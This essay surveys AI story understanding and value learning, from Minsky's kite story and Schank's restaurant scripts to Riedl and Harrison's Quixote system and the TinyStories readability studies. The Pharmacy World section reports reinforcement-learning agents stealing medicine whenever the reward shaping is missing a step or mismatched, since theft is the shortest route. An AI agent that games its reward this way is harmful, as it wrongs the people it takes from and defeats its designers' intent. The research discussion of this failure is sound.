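# How AI systems understand stories, and whether they can learn human values from literature

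## What understanding a story requires

Story understanding is a branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to build programs that can answer questions about a story, including questions whose answers the text doesn't state. Researchers began in the early 1970s by writing down by hand the everyday knowledge that readers bring to a text. Today they mostly use language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The work matters for ordinary uses of AI, since people explain themselves, complain and give instructions largely by telling stories. It also matters for value learning, which means getting an AI system to acquire human values from data instead of hand-written rules. Some researchers have proposed using literature as that data, because novels and fables are full of characters behaving well and badly. Whether a machine could learn from them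 depends on what a reader has to do to get anything out of a story, and even a four-sentence story requires a reader to do a great deal.

### What a reader adds

Jane gets an invitation to Jack's birthday party. She wonders whether he would like a kite. She shakes the piggy bank in her room, and it makes no sound.

Stories like this appear in elementary school reading books. Marvin Minsky (1974) used this one in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* to show how little of what we understand is stated in the text. Most young readers see at once that Jane wants to give Jack a kite and has no money to buy one, although the words "present" and "money" never appear.

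People reading this story for pleasure fill in, without noticing, much that it leaves out. They supply causes: Jane thinks of a kite because guests bring presents to birthday parties, and the bank is silent because it is empty. They also supply goals. Jane wants to give Jack something he will like, so she needs money to buy it. Most readers will suppose that she is disappointed, though the story doesn't say so. They also fill in omitted steps and the reasons for them. Jane must have walked to her room and picked up the bank, and she was shaking it to get coins out or to hear whether there were any.

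How people infer so quickly that a silent piggy bank is empty is less obvious. Minsky thought that every child remembers a specific scenario about piggy banks. He found that many people preferred to explain the inference by the general principle that a hard container which makes no noise when shaken has nothing loose inside. He thought this missed the point, because a story that required reasoning from general principles would not be instantly intelligible to most readers. Much of the programming work of the 1970s rested on the same view as Minsky's, and its designers stored knowledge situation by situation.

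### Events, telling and narrator

Everything on that list concerns what happened to Jane. But somebody also tells the story, and chooses what order to tell it in and what to leave out. The French literary theorist Gérard Genette complained in *Narrative Discourse* (English edition 1980) that the word "narrative" is used for three different things, which he illustrated with the *Odyssey*. The first is Ulysses's adventures between the fall of Troy and his arrival on Calypso's island. The second is the speech he gives about them to the Phaeacians, which fills Books IX to XII. The third is the act of giving that speech, which is as much an action as killing his wife's suitors. Genette called these story, narrative and narrating. AI researchers more often call them fabula, discourse and narration, as the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*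 (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) does. In plain words, they are the events, the telling and the narrator.

The separation matters because each one can change while the others stay the same. Jane's story could begin with the silent piggy bank and leave the party until the end. The events would be the same, but the reader would be puzzled for two sentences. Jack's jealous sister could tell the story instead. In Genette's own example, if Ulysses is lying, the adventures he describes never happened, and a reader who believes him has the events wrong.

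Readers also need to distinguish the narrator from the author. Marcel Proust published the first volume of *In Search of Lost Time* in November 1913, but within the fiction its narrator, also called Marcel, writes it well after the First World War. Opinions that a narrator voices therefore belong to the narrator, and anyone hoping to learn values from novels can't assume that the author shares them.

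### Scripts and the early programs

The first story-understanding programs dealt only with events, which were already difficult. In one example from Eugene Charniak's *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension* (1972), Janet wants Jack's paints, looks at the picture he is painting, and tells him that the paints make it look funny. A child can tell that she says this because she hopes Jack will give up the paints. Charniak's model was meant to reach such answers by relating each line to background knowledge and generating questions about the story as it went along. He stored much of the knowledge in small rules, called demons, that stayed inactive until a particular kind of event occurred.

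One of these rules resolves an ambiguous pronoun in the kite story. A friend warns Jane that Jack already has a kite and will make her "take it back". The kite mentioned last is Jack's old one, so a program that relied on grammar alone would conclude that Jane has to return that one. Charniak's rule is roughly that if the recipient may not like a present, it can be expected to go back to the shop. Under this rule, "it" can only be the new kite. Other cases remained unsolved. In one, a goat wanders into the yard where Jack is painting and gets covered in paint, and his mother asks Jack whether he did "that". No word in the story names what "that" refers to, and Charniak offered no specific solution. Minsky described the thesis as basically a study and not a debugged system.

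Working programs arrived with scripts, which are stored descriptions of how familiar situations normally unfold. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the idea, and *Using Knowledge to Understand* (Schank, 1975) set out the standard example, a restaurant meal from the customer's point of view. The restaurant script has four scenes, and within each scene every action creates the conditions for the next. Schank applied the script to a short text in which John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless, and asks the waitress to yell at the chef for him.

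The program calls up the script when the word "restaurant" appears in the context of someone getting a meal, but it should not do so for a sentence about a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant. Once it has the script, the program matches each statement to a step in the sequence and fills in the steps the story leaves out.

| Scene | Actions in the script | Given in the text | Filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
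| Entering | go in, find a table, go to it, sit down | John goes in | he found a table and sat down |
| Ordering | receive menu, read it, decide, tell the waitress | he orders a hamburger | he had a menu and read it |
| Eating | receive the food, eat it | he finds it tasteless | the food came and he ate it |
| Exiting | ask for the check, tip the waitress, pay the cashier, leave | nothing | the whole scene, by default |

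John's request about the chef fits nowhere in the table. Schank assigned it to a smaller script for complaining, which attaches to the restaurant script at that point. The script also explains why the text can speak of "the waitress" as though the reader had already met her. (A human reader might have doubts about the tip.)

Schank's group at Yale built a program along these lines called SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). *What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) includes a session in which SAM answers questions about a story. John orders lobster, gets quick service, leaves a large tip and goes. The text never mentions him eating, but when asked, SAM answered that he ate lobster and that the waiter brought it. Asked whether John enjoyed it, SAM replied "Probably". It could also explain that John paid the bill so that he could leave, because the script included a hierarchy of goals, and SAM answered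 "why" questions by finding the next goal at the same level or a higher one.

This is impressive for 1975, but it works only as long as nothing unusual happens. In Lehnert's example, a waiter drops a hamburger on the floor on his way from the kitchen, and John eats it and leaves. Asked why John ate it, people answer that he must not have known it was dropped. To reach that answer, a program would have to detect that eating the hamburger is odd, then find the one assumption whose removal makes it normal. Lehnert called the general problem far from resolved. In an example from Schank that involves no script, John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and decides to go and get some arsenic. To handle such stories, Schank proposed a second kind of stored knowledge, plans, which link general goals such as power to the ways people try to reach them. He judged the plan for power so complex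 that he started with a simpler world of talking bears looking for food.

### Why hand-written knowledge did not scale

Schank and Abelson, in *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, conceded that nobody could put in every possible script for every possible story. Bower and colleagues (1979), who were among the psychologists who took up scripts as a theory of human memory, wrote that each person acquires hundreds, with private variations. Writing hundreds of scripts would be a big but finite job, but there was no visible end to the knowledge needed when a story left its script, as the dropped hamburger and the arsenic do. Stories worth telling usually leave their scripts. Mark Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, observed that all stories interesting enough to tell are in some sense outliers. He also blamed the labour of writing knowledge by hand for keeping programs inside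 small, prepared domains.

An alternative was to have machines collect the knowledge from stories, but Riedl saw a difficulty with this too, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. A news report of a bank robbery describes what made that robbery unusual, so a program that read only such reports would never learn what most bank robberies have in common.

### How language models read stories

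Language models got around much of this by training on far more than stories, and by learning a very simple task, predicting the next word. Roland and So (2026) illustrate the task in *Generative AI & Fictionality* with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. An older model estimated the likelihood of "Call me Ishmael" by counting how often "me" followed "Call" in a collection of text, and how often "Ishmael" followed "me". Modern models replace the counts with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the network predicts the next word, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Older models commonly used only the previous two words, while the latest can use millions.

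A program that has to guess what comes after "The waiter brought her the" will guess better if its numbers reflect what waiters usually bring, so over billions of guesses, regularities about restaurants end up in the network without anyone writing a restaurant script. The same goes for presents and piggy banks. Some of what novelists leave out appears in other texts, such as children's books that explain a visit to the doctor. This first, broad phase of training is called pretraining. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, which is training on a smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose, such as making the model a helpful assistant. Current models easily handle short, simple stories like the one about Jane's kite.

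The first GPT model, in 2018, learned from about seven thousand novels, and roughly a third of the 170,000 or so books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. To find out what difference novels make, Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, a small model from the same period as the first GPT. BERT fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They trained one copy only on Wikipedia and the other on the same amount of text, a quarter of it fiction. On passages from unseen novels, the copy trained partly on fiction guessed 66% of hidden words correctly, against 54% for the other. The passages where fiction helped most all had several characters, often with one reading another's intentions from a face or a gesture. BERT is far too old and small to show what current models can do with a novel. But the experiment does show that a model can learn patterns in how fictional people deal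 with one another from prediction alone, without any hand-written account of them.

### The problem of famous books

Because models learn from so much text, their understanding of stories is hard to test. A model that explains a famous novel well may have worked out the explanation from the novel's text, or it may be repeating material from its training data.

Part of the problem is that models have memorised some books. Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) found in *Speak, Memory* that GPT-4 had memorised many books, especially science fiction and fantasy, popular older works and bestsellers, and that GPT models did better on memorised books at tasks such as estimating how much time passes in a scene. *OWL* (2025) reports high recall for *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* and almost none for less prominent works. In *Beyond Math* (2024), replacing the characters' names lowered models'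 accuracy on questions about stories, though this change should matter little to a reader who had followed the plot.

Published commentary is the harder part because it already contains the interpretation. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) warn in *From annotation to reasoning* that a model tested on a familiar canonical work may reproduce criticism from its training data. They recommend testing on less familiar works and on works held out of training.

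Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, tried another check while using language models to look for biblical echoes in Cormac McCarthy's novels. Three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro) received thirteen short passages. Some came from the novels, some were imitations with nothing biblical in them, and four were imitations with a planted echo of the King James Bible. A different model had written those four minutes before, so no critic can have discussed them, and all three models identified the source every time. They did worst on the passage that scholars have discussed most, in which the clocks in *The Road* stop at 1:17, a time that critics connect to Revelation 1:17. Two models missed the link, and the third suggested it only tentatively.

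So recalled criticism cannot fully explain such answers, although the models did have to remember the Bible. But four planted passages are few, and a reader who spots an echo still has to interpret it. Hershcovich and colleagues give an example from Karen Blixen, whose narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". Tracing the phrase to Revelation is easier than deciding what the comparison means. Scholars could defend reading it as a hint of her approaching death, as gentle comedy about a practical woman inspecting heaven, or as both.

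### The argument against learning values from literature

These difficulties feed an argument about value learning, which has three premises:

1. Literature carries human values.
2. Recovering those values requires interpretation.
3. Machines interpret poorly.

Therefore machines can learn little about human values from literature.

Riedl's paper offers some support for each step of this argument, though he drew a more hopeful conclusion. He wrote that humanity has no user manual to scan into a computer, but that it does have the fiction of its cultures, in which protagonists act out their society's values in everything from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. He added that stories rarely make those values explicit, so a computer would probably need to understand stories as well as a human does to extract them. In 2016 he thought that computers could not yet reliably understand stories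 told by people. He and Brent Harrison instead started with simple stories that crowd workers wrote to order.

"Interpretation" in the second premise covers several tasks. A reader may have to catch subtext, which is meaning beneath the literal content, decode a metaphor, or recognize that a narrator is lying. Above all, the reader has to distinguish conduct that a story merely shows from conduct it presents as right. A novel narrated by a murderer, for example, doesn't usually present murder as right. The third premise is a claim about the machines of 2016, and machines have changed a great deal since then. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a machine can get values out of a book only by interpreting it as a human reader would, and not in some other way while learning to predict its words.

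## Teaching an agent with stories written to order

If machines interpret stories poorly, one remedy is to give them stories that need hardly any interpretation. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology tried this in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016). They argued that programmers can't list every value a machine should respect, so the machine has to learn them. They proposed that an AI able to read and understand stories could learn the values that members of a culture follow without spelling them out. They also described early work on Quixote, a system that turns stories into a training signal for a program.

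In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl imagined giving a computer the television, films and books of an entire society and having it work out the society's values. But he said Quixote had received only "very simple stories, very childlike stories, really kind of procedures", such as one in which John walks to the bank and stands in line for the teller.

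Even simple stories have an advantage over demonstrations, a common way of training a machine by example. A person giving a demonstration has to know the machine's environment and act in it, whereas almost anyone can tell a story. Riedl also pointed out that stories can state what characters are thinking, which demonstrations can't show.

### Stories a program could read

The method of collecting such stories was a few years older. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, wanted scripts like Schank's restaurant script without having to write them by hand. One model of behaviour in restaurants had taken 87 rules, and a game about going to a prom had taken more than 5,000. Li's team, which included Riedl, instead hired anonymous workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For roughly 60 cents, a worker would write a short account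 of a typical visit to a fast-food restaurant or a typical date at the cinema.

The workers had to follow four rules:

- Call every character by a proper name.
- Describe one activity in each sentence.
- Use one verb per sentence.
- Avoid conditional, compound and complex sentences.

One of the resulting stories begins "John drives to the restaurant. John stands in line. John orders food." The story is deliberately dull. It uses proper names so that the program doesn't have to work out what a pronoun refers to, which was the difficulty with "take it back" in Charniak's kite story. Each sentence describes one activity, so the program can treat it as a step. Li and colleagues limited the grammar because they considered the language software of the time immature. They also needed every story to describe the same situation in chronological order, without flashbacks.

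The researchers did not use existing text because writers tend to omit the usual steps, which the program needed to learn. Some situations also hardly appear in existing text. News articles, for example, seldom explain how to take someone to the cinema. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues explained in *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd* that even how-to websites were unsuitable because they omit very common situations, mix instructions with recommendations, and are full of complicated conditions.

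Paid workers leave things out too. Another restaurant story starts with Mary looking at the menu and leaves out her arrival. But different people skip different steps, so thirty accounts of the same outing fill many of one another's gaps.

### From sentences to a plot graph

To combine the accounts, the program has to identify which sentences describe the same event. It compares every pair of sentences by their grammar, the meanings of their words, and how far through its story each one comes. Position matters because a couple at the cinema may wait in line twice, once for tickets and once for popcorn. The program groups similar sentences into clusters, treats each cluster as one event, and discards sentences that fit no cluster.

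Li and colleagues tried this on 30 restaurant stories and 68 stories about cinema dates, and compared the clusters with ones they had made by hand. For restaurants, 88% of the links the program made between sentences were correct, and it found 69% of the links it should have made. For dates, which people describe in more varied and colloquial language, the figures were 84% and 59%.

The program then works out the order of events by a kind of vote. Suppose that *n* stories contain both event A and event B, and that *k* of them put A first. The program calculates

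confidence = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2ⁿ, summed from *i* = 1 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* stories out of *n*. This is roughly the chance of getting no more than *k* heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin, so it is high when the stories agree more than coin tosses would. The program accepts "A before B" if the confidence passes a threshold, and a value of about 0.7 worked well. With ten stories, six in agreement would be enough (0.83) and five would not (0.62). A further step restores some rejected orderings where they bring the script closer to the spacing of events in the stories.

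Li and colleagues asked 144 other workers to check the order of events in the cinema script built from the hand-made clusters. Where the program put one event directly before another, the workers agreed 70% of the time, and they always agreed on pairs where their answers were unanimous. Where the program left two events unordered, the workers agreed only 28% of the time, so it had missed some orderings.

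This procedure finds the usual course of events and leaves out events too rare to place with confidence. One rare event Li's team found in the cinema stories was Sally slapping John. A human reader learns something from the slap about how not to behave on a date, but it is of little use to a program designed to find what normally happens.

The finished structure is called a plot graph. *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) defines it as a set of events, with arrows showing which must come before which and links between events that can't occur in the same story. The links deal with a fault in the 2012 scripts, which allowed a customer to drive up to the takeaway window and then sit down inside. A program called Scheherazade builds plot graphs. According to Georgia Tech's press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Scheherazade passes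 the graph to Quixote, which converts it into rewards.

### From a plot graph to rewards

Quixote relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, repeatedly acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The agent gradually changes its choices to maximize the total reward.

What the agent learns therefore depends on what is rewarded. If it has to fetch medicine and is rewarded only for bringing the medicine home, it will tend to steal, because stealing takes the fewest actions. Riedl and Harrison called such conduct "psychotic-appearing", although the agent is taking the shortest route and not acting out of malice. They proposed rewarding the agent for steps along the way as well, and using stories to determine which steps to reward.

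Quixote first writes out every story that the plot graph permits and merges them into a tree. Stories share a branch until their events differ, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete story. Quixote tracks the agent's position in the tree as it moves about. Each time the agent performs one of the possible next events, it receives a reward and advances to that event. Because rewards depend on the agent's position in the tree, it can't keep earning them by walking in and out of the bank.

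Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, set the basic reward for advancing at 10 points and multiplied it by the share of stories in which the event occurs. The agent earns the full 10 points for an event that occurs in every story and 5 for one that occurs in half of them. It loses 1 point for any other action. The researchers chose 10 because it worked in their environment, and they expected other environments to need a different number.

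The stories as a group define the acceptable ways of doing the task, and the agent looks for the most efficient of these ways, so it doesn't have to copy any one story. It learns whatever the stories leave out by trial and error. For example, a story can skip from the bank to the pharmacy, but the agent has to find its way across the map.

### Pharmacy World

The main test took place in Pharmacy World, a simple grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent must bring medicine back to the house. Strong medicine is better than weak, but buying it requires a prescription as well as money, and a quarter of medical examinations don't result in a prescription. The agent can also steal what it needs.

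Harrison and colleagues gave Quixote 213 stories, which formed a tree with 827 nodes, and trained the agent over 200,000 episodes, each a complete attempt at the task. The trained agent first went to the clinic to be examined, then withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong medicine and went home. If the clinic gave it no prescription, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak medicine. It didn't steal in any of these cases.

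Harrison and Riedl explain that all 213 stories came from a single plot graph, which they had constructed by hand. The graph has thirteen events, from leaving the house to going home, and the stories differ only in which of these events occur and in what order. The events include buying medicine but not stealing it. The researchers also decided by hand which action in the grid each event stood for.

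In Pharmacy World, people decided what the stories meant and which conduct was acceptable before the agent began to learn, and no program read anything. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a story that has already been interpreted. The agent even coped with failed examinations, which a fixed list of steps would not have got it through. But the experiment offers no evidence on the harder question of whether a machine can find the values in a text.

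Harrison and colleagues also asked 83 people to judge the agent online over several weeks. They made 199 comparisons, each time watching two replays and choosing which agent had acted more like a human, or saying that the two were equally humanlike. One replay always showed the Quixote agent. The other showed either a baseline agent, rewarded only for bringing medicine home, or a "human" agent, which copied what the majority of three human players had done.

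| Quixote agent compared with | Examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Other more humanlike | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | succeed | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Baseline agent | first one fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline agent | both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human agent | succeed | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human agent | first one fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human agent | both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Participants preferred the Quixote agent to the baseline in 74 of 108 comparisons. They preferred the human agent to Quixote in 42 of 91, and Quixote to the human agent in 14. Some of these preferences are noise. When the examinations succeed, the Quixote agent and the human agent do the same things, yet participants picked one as more humanlike in 12 of 33 responses.

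When an examination failed, the human players kept trying to get a prescription before they turned to anything else, while the Quixote agent went to the bank between attempts because that was more efficient. Harrison and colleagues suspected that switching tasks this way looked unnatural, though it isn't immoral. The participants were judging how human the agent seemed, so their answers are only indirect evidence about whether it had learned good conduct.

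### When events and actions did not match

The agent behaved well when the stories and the matching of events to actions were both perfect. Harrison and colleagues then introduced imperfections to see how it would behave if software had to do the matching.

In one set of trials, they removed a single event from the tree, as if the software had found no action to match it. This did no harm for most events, but the agent stole when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying strong medicine or buying weak medicine.

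This is because buying something in Pharmacy World takes two actions, asking for it and then buying it, while stealing takes one. The agent loses 1 point for any action that doesn't advance the story, so once buying no longer earns a reward, the agent loses 2 points by buying and 1 by stealing. It had never learned that stealing was wrong, because stealing had always carried the same penalty as any other wasted move. It had learned only that buying earned more points.

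In another set of trials, software matched the events to actions. It used word2vec, a method from 2013 that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The software averaged the lists for all the words in an event, did the same for the label of each action, and matched the two if their averages were close enough. Sometimes an event matched several actions, as when "Go to pharmacy" matched both going into the pharmacy and going out of it. This was harmless, because the agent can never do both at the same moment.

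"Buy strong drugs" caused more trouble because the software matched it both to purchasing the drugs and to picking them up, which in Pharmacy World amounts to stealing if the agent hasn't asked for them first. Picking them up was quicker, so the agent stole them unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step. The software's mistake is easy to understand, since people who say they are picking up a prescription intend to pay for it.

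Harrison and colleagues concluded that wherever an unacceptable shortcut exists, someone has to tune the rewards precisely to steer the agent away from it. That weakens the case for Quixote considerably, because learning from stories was meant to spare designers from anticipating every kind of misconduct. Here they had to know where the agent might steal to stop it.

The trials also support the second premise of the argument against learning from literature, that recovering values requires interpretation. A small error about the meaning of a word turned an honest customer into a thief. The trials provide much less evidence about the third premise, because word2vec gives "pick" and "up" the same numbers in every sentence. Current language models take the surrounding words into account and would easily tell a purchase from a theft in a story this simple.

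### Learning to rob a bank

Quixote eventually got stories that other people had written. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), a separate paper with the same main title, used 60 accounts by crowd workers of how a bank robbery would go. The workers had to write simple sentences, with one verb each and no pronouns, about a robber called John and a bank teller called Sally. In one story, John shows Sally his gun, takes the money and leaves. Sally calls the police, who catch him, and he is convicted.

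This was closer to reading, because software sorted the workers' sentences into events and worked out their order. It produced about 350,000 possible plots, most of them small variations on one another. The researchers then trained agents in Robbery World, an environment with 97 possible actions for John, Sally and the police. Each agent chose the actions for all the characters.

Without stories, the results were absurd. When any ending earned a reward, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When only a successful escape earned one, John opened the cash register himself, took the money and left without dealing with Sally. With stories, and events matched to actions by hand, the characters acted out a robbery that followed one of the plots.

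Harrison and Riedl also used software to do the matching, at three levels of strictness. The strictest setting left only 3 plots, and the police disappeared from the robbery because none of their actions matched an event. The middle setting left 52 plots and worked about as well as matching by hand. The loosest left 2,936, and behaviour became strange. John kept showing Sally his gun because the software had matched that action to many unrelated events. The agent was still following a plot from the stories, so that measure does little to guarantee sensible behaviour.

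This experiment's success is awkward for value learning, because the method taught the agent what usually happens in a bank robbery, not what is right. Georgia Tech had announced that Quixote would reward an agent for acting like the protagonist of a story instead of randomly or like the antagonist, but the central character in these stories is a bank robber. Every action that moved the plot forward had the same basic reward, whether John was threatening Sally or the police were arresting John. The method would have taught the agent what usually happens at a wedding in the same way. In Pharmacy World, what usually happened was also right, but only because the researchers had written the stories that way.

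### What remained to be done

Riedl called Quixote a "primitive first step" towards moral reasoning in machines, best suited to robots with a limited purpose. Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil* quotes a warning from the original proposal that extreme circumstances might still produce psychotic-appearing behaviour. In another Science Friday piece, Riedl said it was hard to work out what a story's morals and values are and how they appear. Quixote had no component for doing that.

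The Pharmacy World papers list more practical gaps. The researchers still had to choose the size of the rewards by hand. The first version also assumed that every event in a story matched something the agent could do, which would be true of few novels. The papers mention learning complex values from stories only as a possible future use.

In August 2017, Riedl described further problems at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017). Sets of stories about a single situation were useful but hard to create, so they had become a bottleneck. He thought that to get past it, researchers would need to apply deep learning, which trains large neural networks, to stories from the internet, but nobody yet knew how. One obstacle was that the next thing in a story isn't always the next thing that happened. He also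 thought it nearly impossible to guarantee that a machine would never harm anyone, even by accident. It seemed more reasonable to him to aim for machines that share our values and generally act on them.

Later work automated more of the interpretation. In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023), again including Riedl, had an agent extract one network of facts from an example story and another from its own surroundings. The agent then received a reward for making its surroundings resemble the story. They tested this in text-based games. The agent still learned by imitating an example that somebody had chosen.

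The question of who should choose the stories came up early. Riedl told Vice that he was uncomfortable choosing them himself, because whoever does so claims to know better than society what is right. He preferred to give the machine everything a culture had produced, including stories with antiheroes, and let it find the average behaviour. On the radio, the presenter Ira Flatow objected that anyone who learned from television would think life was all shooting. Riedl replied that machine learning picks out whatever is most common, and that antiheroes are a small minority.

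This reply is hard to reconcile with Riedl's observation, in the same year, that stories worth telling are outliers. A large collection of crime novels contains many murders and few people waiting quietly at a pharmacy, so what is common in fiction may be a poor guide to what people approve of. Riedl gave a better answer in the same interview when he said that villains tend to get what they deserve, so a machine could learn which conduct ends badly. To learn this from a novel, a machine would have to connect an act with consequences that may come hundreds of pages later and recognize them as deserved. The bank robbery stories made the lesson easier, since John is arrested and convicted a few sentences after the crime, but Quixote did not take this into account when assigning rewards.

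## What makes generated stories simpler than human ones

Riedl and his colleagues had to pay people to write simple stories for teaching a machine. Language models can now write such stories on request in any quantity. But "simple" can mean at least three things, and a story may be simple in one way but not in another.

A story can be simple in three ways. It can be readable, with short sentences and common words. It can be statistically simple, meaning that its word sequences are repetitive and predictable. Website terms and conditions are hard to read but statistically simple, since anyone who has read a few could guess much of the next one. A story can also be explicit, stating its causes, feelings and moral outright. Minsky's story about Jane and the kite is very readable but not explicit, because the reader has to work out that Jane has no money.

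The second premise of the argument against learning values from literature is that readers have to interpret a story to find its values, so the argument is about how explicitly stories state their values. The best-known research on simple stories, however, is about vocabulary and predictability.

### Stories for very small models

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked how small a language model could be and still write coherent English. A model's size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. At the time, models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that the cause was the breadth of the training text rather than the English language itself, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to learn a great many facts along with grammar. They wanted text that had grammar, plots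 and everyday reasoning but covered only what a three- or four-year-old knows.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. The main difficulty was that these models kept producing much the same children's story, even at settings meant to vary their output. Eldan and Li therefore compiled a list of about 1,500 basic words and asked for each story to include one verb, one noun and one adjective chosen from it at random. An even split between the three kinds of word would allow 125 million combinations. Each story also had to include a random selection of features, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a moral or a bad ending.

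GPT-3.5 was asked for a story containing the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", some dialogue and a bad ending. It wrote about Lily, who finds decorations in the attic of an ancient house and puts them up in her room. Thunder frightens her, her mother promises that it will pass soon, and then the roof falls in. The narrator explains that Lily is sad because her room isn't pretty anymore. Readers have to infer Jane's disappointment over the kite, but here the narrator states both the feeling and the reason for it.

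Eldan and Li trained small models on these stories, usually in less than a day on a single graphics processor. They gave each model the beginning of a new story to complete and had GPT-4 grade the result out of ten as if it were a pupil's work. A model with fewer than 10 million parameters scored 7.7 for grammar and 8.0 for consistency with the beginning. GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and was trained on much broader text, scored 6.4 and 6.0. The small models did less well on creativity. The best scored 7.1, while GPT-4 gave its own stories 8.2.

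In one test, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. A model with 28 million parameters wrote that the soup was too bitter, and had Tom apologize and find her some bread and cheese. GPT-2 XL, which is more than fifty times as large, had Tom tell Jane that her soup "has to be fresh like your daughter". The smallest models still made mistakes in simple reasoning. In another test, Lily likes cats and dogs, her mother refuses her a dog, and the prompt ends as Lily asks for something "instead". A model with 2.5 million parameters had her ask her mother for a dog, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

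### Why hard words did no harm

Other researchers often described Eldan and Li's results as showing that small models, like small children, learn best from easy words, though Eldan and Li didn't claim this. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) tested the idea in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, using stories that were as formulaic as TinyStories but much harder to read.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, to write two sets of stories. The child-level set followed the TinyStories recipe. The adult-level set kept the template's structure and list of story features, but the prompt asked for vocabulary suited to college-educated adults, and the words each story had to include came from vocabulary for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. For comparison, they used FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered collection of web pages. Each body of text contained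 about a billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick first checked that the adult-level stories really were harder. The traditional way to do this is with a formula such as Flesch–Kincaid, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula measures only length, so a short, obscure word counts as easy. On texts that people had already rated, its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ratings by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reached 0.74, so the researchers used that model to judge readability. They also used it to judge coherence, meaning whether a text is logical and flows.

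| Text | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Readability | Coherence | Distinct word sequences | Learnability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2.4 | 92.6 | 90.1 | few | near 1 |
| Child-level stories | 2.2 | 92.7 | 89.5 | few | near 1 |
| Adult-level stories | 9.6 | 64.8 | 94.4 | few | near 1 |
| Web pages | 10.7 | 68.2 | 77.4 | many | well below 1 |

The model rated the adult-level stories as slightly harder to read than the web pages, but the stories were much more repetitive. To measure repetition, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick took 100 million tokens of each text and counted the distinct sequences of each length from one to eight tokens. For example, "The little girl was happy and the little girl was tired" contains nine three-word sequences but only seven distinct ones, because two occur twice. The fewer distinct sequences a text has for its length, the easier it is to predict. All the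 generated stories had far fewer than the web pages.

The researchers then trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model went through its training text ten times. It then continued 1,000 short excerpts held back from training, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated the coherence of the continuations.

Small models could learn to write coherent stories from text with hard words. A 33-million-parameter model trained on the adult-level stories continued such stories about as coherently as Llama-3.1-70B, which is roughly two thousand times larger. Models trained on the child-level stories did equally well with child-level stories. Models trained on the adult-level stories also became coherent sooner, scoring above 85 for coherence after one pass through the text, while those trained on either set of children's stories started lower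 and needed more passes to catch up.

Models trained on web pages wrote less coherently, but web pages are less coherent to begin with, so even a perfect imitation of them would score lower. To allow for this, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick defined a learnability ratio:

learnability ratio = coherence of the model's output ÷ coherence of its training text

If a model trained on the web pages wrote text that scored 50, its ratio would be 50 ÷ 77.4, or about 0.65, meaning its text scored well below its training text. The ratio was close to 1 for all the generated stories and much lower for web pages, although the web pages were about as readable as the adult-level stories.

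The likely explanation is that words that are hard for a child aren't hard for a model in the same way. A model turns every word into numbers before processing it, so "gregarious" is no more difficult than "friendly" if it appears often enough and in similar contexts, as it does in stories made from a template with a fixed word list. Web pages cover far more subjects in far more formats, so any one pattern recurs less often, and a small model has little room to store all the patterns.

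This explanation fits the results, but Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick didn't vary repetitiveness while holding everything else constant. Their texts fall into two clusters, generated and collected, which also differ in other ways. Web pages are messier, for instance, and many aren't stories. The experiment is better evidence that hard vocabulary does no harm than that repetition fully explains the results. It also shows little about literature, because it compared the generated texts with web text and not with novels, which tell stories but aren't written from a template.

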